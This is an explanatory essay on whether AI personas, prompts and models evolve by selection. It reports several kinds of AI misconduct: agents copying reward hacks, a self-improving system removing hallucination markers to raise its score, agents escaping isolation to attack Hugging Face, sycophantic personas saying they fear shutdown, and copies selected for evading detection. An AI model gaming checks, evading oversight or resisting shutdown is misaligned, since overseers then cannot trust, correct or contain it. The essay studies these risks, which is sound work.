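In April, users reported that their chatbot had "awakened". In May, many of them introduced it on Reddit with a long statement the chatbot had written about its own existence. By June, users and their chatbots had started projects together, such as websites, campaigns for AI rights, and manifestos intended for the training data of future models. During June and July, some accounts posted almost nothing except chatbot-written text, including long exchanges in which users passed messages between two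 chatbots. Activity fell in August, after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on the 7th. Lopez ordered these stages partly to make the account easier to follow, and individual cases varied a good deal.

Users also shared two kinds of text that could bring a persona back. Seeds are short prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Spores are longer records of a particular persona, which its user can load into a new chat or another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, and about half produced the intended kind of persona. If such a persona then encourages its user to post more seeds, the seed has helped cause its own copying, much as a chain letter does.

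Within days of the withdrawal, users' protests persuaded OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Lopez suspected this might not have been luck, and warned that future models will know the tactic works. But many people who had never met a spiral persona probably liked GPT-4o too, so the protests are weak evidence that the personas caused them. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

The evidence has other limits. Lopez could find only people who posted in public, so personas that encouraged posting are bound to be over-represented, and full transcripts were scarce. Lopez thought that heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible, but had no comparison group of other ChatGPT users. Lopez judged most of the relationships harmful mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs, and that reinforcement is hard to assess from someone's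 posts.

Some users were upset to find that strangers had posted what they took to be their own private discoveries. Lopez took this as a sign that the main themes had arisen separately in most cases, which counts against copying as the main explanation for the spread of spiral personas. If so, the personas spread partly because many conversations set off the same tendency in the same model.

### The pattern and the persona

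Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, asked what Lopez's comparison with parasites would predict. To do so, he first had to identify the parasite. He argued that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is only a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a cold.

Douglas concludes that we can learn little from a persona's kindness about whether the pattern behind it is harmful. Suppose a chatbot writes affectionately and says it is afraid of the conversation ending. A user who is moved by this may spend every evening posting seeds and lose touch with friends. The persona need not be deceptive, because the text spreads through the user's response. Douglas suggests that selection could even favour personas that appear to suffer, or that really do, but he doesn't think this entitles us to ignore what they say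 about their treatment.

Douglas's choice of replicator fits the definition better than the persona does, because users copy text, and a persona exists only while a model is producing it. But it is hard to say what the pattern consists of. If two seeds with different wording produce similar personas, most of the similarity may come from the model rather than the seeds.

### Four routes and the harm each should favour

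How a parasite spreads affects how much harm selection allows, as it does for contagious tumours. Taking more from the host can help the parasite spread faster, but a host that collapses stops spreading it. Suppose one version of a pattern leads a user to recruit one new person every ten weeks for 40 weeks, for a total of four recruits. A more demanding version leads the user to recruit one person every four weeks, but the user breaks down after eight weeks, having recruited only two. The milder version spreads more slowly but gains twice as many recruits from each user.

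The result can change if the amount of text is all that matters. If the first user uploads one page a week and the second uploads ten, the first leaves 40 pages and the second leaves 80. The more harmful version then does better, because the pages stay online after the user has stopped. Douglas applies this reasoning to four routes.

| Route | What spread depends on | Harm to users it should favour |
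|---|---|---|
| A long relationship between a user and a chatbot | The user keeps coming back | Low |
| Users who post seeds and recruit others | The user stays well enough to post | Higher |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Someone uploads the text | Highest |
| Messages between AI systems | No user is needed | No limit from selection, and no clear push either way |

The second route is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Someone who is visibly unwell puts other people off the pattern, but a dramatic breakdown also attracts attention. The third route is slow because each generation has to wait for a company to train a new model. The company also decides which text to use. Douglas expects patterns to specialise in one route, as many parasites do, because a pattern that suits one is likely to do worse on the others.

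He also lists reasons the comparison might fail. People and models can combine pieces of text freely, so a pattern may not have a stable line of descent. Models can reason about what would spread, whereas a parasite cannot. Companies also replace models every few months and can change the conditions in which patterns spread.

### The predictions for late 2026

Douglas made several predictions whose failure would count against his view. He expected distinct strains to appear within about a year, some suited to long relationships and others to fast spread on particular sites. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. He also expected features that help a pattern move between models, such as seed-posting, to last longer than decoration such as spirals and alchemical symbols. If companies tried to suppress the personas, he expected new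 versions to evade those efforts within months. He predicted that cases of harm would be either very mild or very severe.

Reports since then mostly describe a decline. In the discussion of Douglas's essay, the moderator of a Reddit forum estimated that submissions of this kind had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Someone who began tracking cases in 2025 found that December that only about half were still active. A later LessWrong essay, *frontier labs need an antimemetics division*, says that apart from one incident among OpenAI's internal models, memes produced by language models have been "remarkably tame".

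Texts designed to spread also showed little sign of spreading on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, searched about 700,000 posts from before mid-March 2026. They found about 2,000, from some 400 accounts, that seemed designed to make agents pass on an idea. In nearly every cluster of these posts, a few accounts had written most of them, and activity faded when those accounts stopped posting. If one reader in twenty passes a text on, it can keep spreading only if each carrier reaches more than twenty new readers, and none of these texts seems to have come close to that.

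The prediction about strains therefore looks wrong so far. This was a weak test, because a pattern with few carriers goes through few generations, and Douglas had said that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon stayed small. He accepted, though, that parasitology would be of little use for predicting it in that case. The mystical decoration has also lasted better than he expected. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept finding talk of resonance, echoes and consciousness in texts they developed in 2026 for a different purpose. There seem to be no measurements good enough to test the predictions about evasion and harm.

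### Belief and flattery

A commenter on Lopez's article objects that it hardly mentions what the users believe. The commenter compares this to describing Christianity as an unusual kind of text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud to each other. That description might be accurate, but it would leave out that Christians think the text is true. Someone who believes that a conscious being is in distress, and that posting its words will help, has an ordinary reason to post them. On this view, the users are mistaken altruists and "parasite" is the wrong word.

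Lopez replied that a parasite's host may be happy to help it. Another reader added that texts presented as coming from a conscious AI may spread better whether or not the claim is true. The commenter answered that this is a claim about psychology, and that we can't predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to spread them. The commenter seems to be right. Belief is compatible with selection, because it can be what gets a text copied, but an account that leaves belief out ignores the machinery that makes the copies, which is the weakness Griesemer found in thin theories of replicators.

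Other critics think training explains most of the phenomenon. Developers reward chatbots partly for answers that people like, which encourages sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. A commenter on Douglas's essay argued that GPT-4o had simply learned to produce vaguely spiritual text for people who enjoyed it, and that new cases largely stopped when the model was gone.

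Two studies give this some support. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants assessed conversations with simulated troubled users. One noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and asked the user to stay with it, while another found that GPT-5 avoided such claims and calmed the user down. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a perfectly rational user. This user became confident of something false more often as the chatbot became more sycophantic, even when the chatbot stated only facts and the user knew it might be sycophantic. This can happen without any text spreading from person to person.

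Papadopoulos and colleagues tested where the mystical themes come from. They used a language model to write and revise texts over several rounds, keeping those that spread best among AI agents. If selection had produced the themes, they should have been rarer in new texts by the same model. Yet language about resonance appeared in 29% of the new texts and 22% of the selected ones, and themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 96% and 99%. Nearly all the other models they tried produced similar themes. The themes therefore seem to come largely from what models associate with spreading ideas. They may still help texts spread a little, since removing the themes tended to make texts spread less well.

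Flattery and belief together explain most of what Lopez saw. A sycophantic model drew users into the story, and users who believed it told others. If the personas depended on GPT-4o's habits, as this explanation implies, most should have faded after the model was lost. If selection had made them good at spreading, they should have moved to other models and kept growing. Some users did move their personas, but the overall decline fits flattery and belief better.

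### Copying that changes the text

Researchers have shown in laboratory tests that some prompts can lead AI agents to pass them on to other agents. Most of these prompts work on only some models, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions stops nearly all of them. The tests are useful here because the researchers can read every copy.

Papadopoulos and colleagues first let agents retell a set of ideas in their own words. After ten exchanges, some texts still spread as well as before but had lost most of their original message. One that began as an argument for AI rights became a vague promise to treat other minds as real. Critics of memetics had expected this kind of drift.

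The team then followed four other texts through 20 successive exchanges. Agents mostly copied these texts word for word, and only agents that had taken up a text could pass it to the next group. Changed versions of two texts appeared but soon died out, leaving mostly the original wording. Changed versions of the other two persisted, and in a separate test some of them spread better than the originals.

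That process combined copying, variation and selection, and it took only 20 steps. However, the researchers removed each agent's other files between exchanges to track the changes, and every agent met a carrier. When they instead used a copy of a social network, where the text had to compete with other posts, none of the text they developed in the same way spread beyond the first agent.

### Traits hidden in numbers

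Models can also pass traits to other models through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and his colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named that animal as its favourite more often than it had before training, an effect they called subliminal learning. It occurred only when both models had started from the same or nearly the same weights, which suggests that the signal consists of small statistical patterns rather than a hidden message.

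Other researchers later traced the effect, for some of these habits, to the few places in a list where the two models would have chosen different digits. The effect disappeared when they left those digits out of the training.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, showed that the effect is fragile. LoRA saves compute by training a small add-on to a model instead of the model's own weights. In their tests on open models, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One model mentioned wolves in about 9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none. The LoRA explanation may not apply to OpenAI's models, where Cloud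 and colleagues found their most reliable results, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its training service works.

Subliminal learning is copying by Sperber's standard, because the second model gets its preference from the first. But the preference does not cause its own copying. The researchers decided which model would write the numbers and which would learn from them, and they would have done the same for a model that loved owls. There is only one generation, so preferences that spread better have no chance to replace others.

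*Thought Virus* reports something closer to a chain of copying. Unrelated words in one agent's instructions gave it a bias of this kind, which then spread through a network of six agents without further training. The bias weakened along the way but was still measurable at the end. A trait that weakens at every step will eventually vanish unless something restores it, so this too is copying without selection.

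### Cheating among agents

The largest experiments on spread between AI agents concern reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

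Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In other experiments, they could open a record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected by the system. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents' weights never changed, so the whole difference came from what they had read.

Vaid also varied the label without changing the cheat. In one experiment, 96% of agents cheated when the label was "accepted", and 68% did when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed the decision. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents that then saw one still cheated. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

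To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat and 64 to be honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but when they posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

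Some of this spread was clearly more like laughter than copying. The agents already knew how to cheat, and what reached them was largely a sign that cheating was acceptable. Of 68 lone agents that saw no example of cheating but read one sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 cheated. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated after seeing an example wrote its own code. But agents also learned something from the examples. An anonymous piece of cheating code, with no sign that anyone had approved it, raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60.

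The content of a cheat also affected how well it spread. In one comparison, agents followed cheats that other agents had written in 48 of 84 cases, but cheats that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. Selection could act on this variation, but the comparison doesn't show that it did, because Vaid did not follow different cheats through the networks to see whether the better spreaders replaced the others.

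The habit also faded quickly. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem. Improvements in spreading cannot build up if the whole population starts again with each task, just as an ordinary tumour's adaptations end with its host.

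A system that gave cheating agents more work could change this. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking in agents built on four open models. The hacking spread to other agents, including stronger ones. When a system chose which agent should get each task, the hacks could also bias the choice towards the agents that used them. Those agents would then write more of the shared code that others read. This would be a private route like H59's in Eurisko, since a hack would gain influence by looking successful without solving the problem.

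Outside the laboratory, behaviour that spreads between agents is harder to distinguish from behaviour to which they were all already disposed. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, and it shows one agent using exploits that others had suggested. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have supplied methods and excuses to agents that were already inclined to use them.

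## Whole AI models as evolving lineages

Text can pass between AI agents without changing the models that read it, but people also copy and change the models themselves. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, train them further on other data (fine-tuning) and publish the result, which others can change in turn. Some of the resulting lineages have many more descendants than others. Could a lineage grow because of a trait that harms the people who use its models?

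### Three conditions

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. AI models meet all three.

AI models vary because developers release many of them and users fine-tune the open-weight ones, attach small trained add-ons or merge the weights of several models. Inheritance can be very accurate. A downloaded copy is identical to the original, and a fine-tuned one starts from its parent's weights. The newsletter A Letter a Day reports that the coding company Cursor made Composer 2 by fine-tuning Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

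Models also differ in how widely people use and copy them. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports that among models identified as open or closed, open-weight models recently handled 69.1% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But a model's evolutionary success depends on how many later models inherit something from it, and a heavily used model may have few such descendants.

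We can't tell from these conditions which traits will spread. Dog breeding meets them too, and *The causes of COVID-19* quotes the philosopher Robert Brandon's view that artificial selection is a type of natural selection. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether the evolution of AI is more like breeding or evolution in the wild.

### Competition or domestication

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection favours AIs over humans. He expects competition between companies, and between armed forces, to make people hand more decisions to AI systems and check them less. Developers' safety measures would then have less effect on which systems spread. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. For example, if a firm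 can easily switch off one AI system but has built another into its daily operations, the second is more likely to stay in use, even if neither has any desire to survive.

Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they follow Godfrey-Smith in arguing that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical natural selection, small undirected changes build up in separate lineages, and nobody chooses which ones survive. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow from each other's models and decide what to keep.

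Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI models to domestic animals, whose reproduction people control. Dog breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so selection favoured obedience. Boudry and Friederich expect selfish AI systems only if selection is blind, meaning that nobody with foresight directs it. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

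They don't think market competition makes selection blind. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators required it. They concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and is harder to understand. The comparison is also weak because passengers are on the plane when it crashes, whereas a company that buys an AI system to undercut its rivals may leave other people to suffer the harm.

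Part of the disagreement is about the word "selfish". Boudry and Friederich would call an advanced AI agent selfish if its own survival were among its unconditional goals. The system that a firm can't easily switch off is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by theirs. They may be right that developers are not breeding machines that want to dominate us, but systems that are hard to remove could still accumulate.

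### Breeding for intelligence

In *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish between breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. They expect cheating and parasitism to evolve in ecosystem scenarios, even in very simple systems, as happened in Tierra.

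The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several existing breeder scenarios. Two of them, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, use variation and selection to improve the instructions that people give to language models. Another, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs that rediscovered basic machine learning ideas.

Müller and his colleagues think breeding offers less protection than Boudry and Friederich suppose. Farmers selected animals and crops for traits, such as the taste of milk, that didn't affect who controlled reproduction. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that selecting for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely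 to deceive people.

More intelligent systems will probably be better at deception, but whether they are more likely to deceive depends on what else developers select for. Boudry points out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. But this is weak evidence, because a chess program only chooses moves, and playing better doesn't help it do anything else.

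In July 2026, the same journal published a commentary by Boudry and a reply from the three researchers. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong because developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses will miss the problem 99% of the time. At 100 million uses a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times a day.

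Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years without understanding genes. He is right that not understanding the mechanism doesn't make selection blind. But undetected flaws can spread much faster in AI. A dog passes a hidden defect to its puppies over several years, while a company can run thousands of identical copies of a flawed model on the day of its release.

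Boudry also argues that language models don't deceive the way animals do. If a moth's misleading wing markings help it survive, the genes for those markings become more common. He says a deployed model gains no such advantage from deceiving a user. That is plausible for most conversations, but tests before release can favour models whose dangerous behaviour is hard to detect.

Boudry and Friederich objected that a model would hide selfish aims only if it already had some. But a model can behave differently in tests without planning to deceive anyone, as some programs in Cicala and colleagues' simulation did. Boudry and Friederich also said that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers effectively selecting against it. However, if some models already behave differently in tests, a single round of testing can favour them.

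### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and his colleagues think some current research is moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Their leading example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that repeatedly rewrites its own code. It started with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gave it tools and instructions. This code evolved while the language model stayed the same.

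In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code to produce a child. The child then takes a coding test. The system adds the child to the archive if it works and can still edit code, and otherwise discards it. Agents stay in the archive even if they score badly, so the system can choose any of them as a parent later.

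An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of this rule divides the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets 0.5/5 = 0.1, while one that scores 20% and has none gets 0.2, so the weaker agent is twice as likely to be chosen. The rule makes it harder for one successful lineage to take over, whereas the t haplotype faces no such penalty for its past success.

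The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds, producing one new agent in each. The best score on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in fixing existing software, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used in selection but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14% on both. Luck may explain part of the difference between the best agent's two scores, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that happened to do well.

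However, most of the improvement seems to be real. The evolved agents had better editing tools and could make several attempts at a task before choosing one. When the researchers switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

Boudry is right to call this breeding, because Zhang and colleagues chose the benchmarks and the agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for selecting parents. Lenat had protected part of Eurisko's code in a similar way. But such restrictions don't prevent an agent from exploiting the test itself. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to look for ways to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up. An online course, *Darwin Godel Machine*, says that the system learned to remove the markers used to detect hallucinations, which raised its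 score.

An agent that disables the detector can outscore one that hallucinates less, and so leave more descendants without becoming more reliable. People controlled which agents reproduced, but they relied on a score that the agents could manipulate. Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, and they can use the archive to trace changes through each lineage.

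### Many breeders at once

Müller and his colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry answers that thousands of independent breeders also produced dogs and crops. He thinks having many selectors with different preferences makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards one selfish type.

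This argument works for traits on which the selectors disagree. If half of them prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, their choices may cancel out. But suppose they all slightly prefer models that refuse fewer requests, so these models leave 10% more descendants in each round. If they start as 10% of the population, they will make up 43% after 20 rounds. A population can therefore become less cautious even though nobody planned it. Darwin called this kind of breeding unconscious selection, and it falls between deliberate breeding and selection in the wild.

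The dispute over engagement is partly about who benefits from a trait. Müller and colleagues warn that platforms may select models that keep people using them, and that this could bring back selfish traits developers had tried to remove. Boudry compares such models to cigarettes, which companies made addictive to increase their profits. He sees no need to call the models selfish, just as we don't need to say that a poodle's genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs.

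If a company deliberately selects for engagement, Boudry's explanation is enough, because the model does what the company wants and the company's aim accounts for the harm to users. The model would be more like a selfish gene if it stayed in use against the interests of both its users and its developer, for instance by making users so dependent that the developer couldn't withdraw it. The protests that brought back GPT-4o are at most a weak example of this.

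### Escaping control

Müller and his colleagues also argue that imperfect control selects for the ability to escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI agent are running, and 100 of them have a trait that helps them avoid detection. A search deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. The evasive copies then make up about 0.5% of the survivors. If the survivors multiply equally back to a million before each new search, the second search raises this share to 20% and the third to 93%.

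If the copies couldn't multiply between searches, the evasive share would rise just as quickly, but only about 13 copies would remain after the third search. Imperfect searches can therefore work if something else stops the survivors from reproducing. The argument also requires that copies inherit the evasive trait.

Boudry accepts this argument for AI systems that have gone feral, meaning that they reproduce without human control. He expects a continuing arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, rather than a permanent victory for either side. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though DFT1 could still do so to Tasmanian devils. Domestic animals and plants sometimes return to the wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such cases, says domestication can make it harder for organisms to thrive there but doesn't always stop them.

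Some AI systems can already copy themselves. The *Reply to Boudry* cites one experiment in which they did so without explicit prompting and another in which they exploited weaknesses in the computers they copied themselves to. Müller and his colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone is also not enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses replicate without mutating, so there are no variants for selection to act on.

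An agent might be able to replicate by copying only its template, such as its instructions and memory files, rather than a whole model. Each copy could send requests to a model that a company runs. The discussion of *Personality Self-Replicators* on LessWrong suggests that the first such agents would probably rely on leading commercial models. The companies running those models could stop the agents by closing their accounts, but would lose this control if the agents switched to open-weight models on other computers.

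In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a test for whether an AI system could become an evolving lineage. They ask whether it can create new instances of itself, pass on its code or memory, introduce changes, undergo selection, and act on the outside world. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets the first four conditions under researchers' control, but its agents ran in isolated environments with limited network access.

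Rana and Singh also describe Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent revises its instructions, skills and memory during a continuous run. It can also update its underlying model without restarting. This is closer to learning than to natural selection, because a single agent changes over time. It could become part of an evolving population if people or the agent made copies that kept these changes and some copies spread more than others.

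The practical disagreement is smaller than the theoretical one. Rana and Singh want developers to record each system's lineage and prevent the system from deploying itself without supervision. Müller and his colleagues want complete, central human control over reproduction, which is no longer possible for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but rejects a general appeal to precaution, because delaying a useful technology can also cause harm.

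### People and AI as one unit

Conflict between people and AI might decrease if they came to reproduce together, since each would then depend on the other's success. The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg raised this possibility in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They were thinking of events such as the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe merged into one organism and one of them evolved into mitochondria.

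In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes three ways people and AI could become more closely linked. In the first, AI systems don't reproduce, but they affect which people do well and have children. This could change human evolution without creating a joint unit that reproduces. In the second, AI lineages reproduce independently and form partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit AI systems derived from the ones their parents used.

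Partners that reproduce separately can have conflicting interests. Rainey says that keeping them aligned would require policing, sanctions or the ability to choose a different partner. People might, for example, inspect AI systems, cut off those that cause harm or switch to others. These measures would work only if people could recognise a harmful system and manage without it.

If AI systems passed only from parents to children, that rule could restrain conflict. Suppose couples who use one assistant have an average of two children, while those who use a more demanding one have 1.6. If every child receives a copy of the parents' assistant, the demanding assistant leaves fewer copies and becomes rarer. But if it also spreads to an average of 0.6 children in other families, it leaves 2.2 copies and becomes more common. Software is easy to copy between families, so the restraint would probably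 be weak unless an institution enforced the rule.

Even a joint unit with little internal conflict might not be good for people. The microbes that became mitochondria lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in a similar position, even though they created AI. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg says such a change need not be threatening, because earlier losses of autonomy produced more complex and stable forms of life. But a stable unit can persist without serving the interests of all its parts.

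Selection on families and their AI systems would be slow because human generations are long, but businesses could change faster. Rainey suggests that a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions could become part of an AI system that can be copied to a new place, where it recruits new staff. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that reproduced most reliably. Rainey expects that such businesses would tend to keep employees who followed the AI system's routines. Leaving would give employees little protection if most other employers used descendants of the same system.
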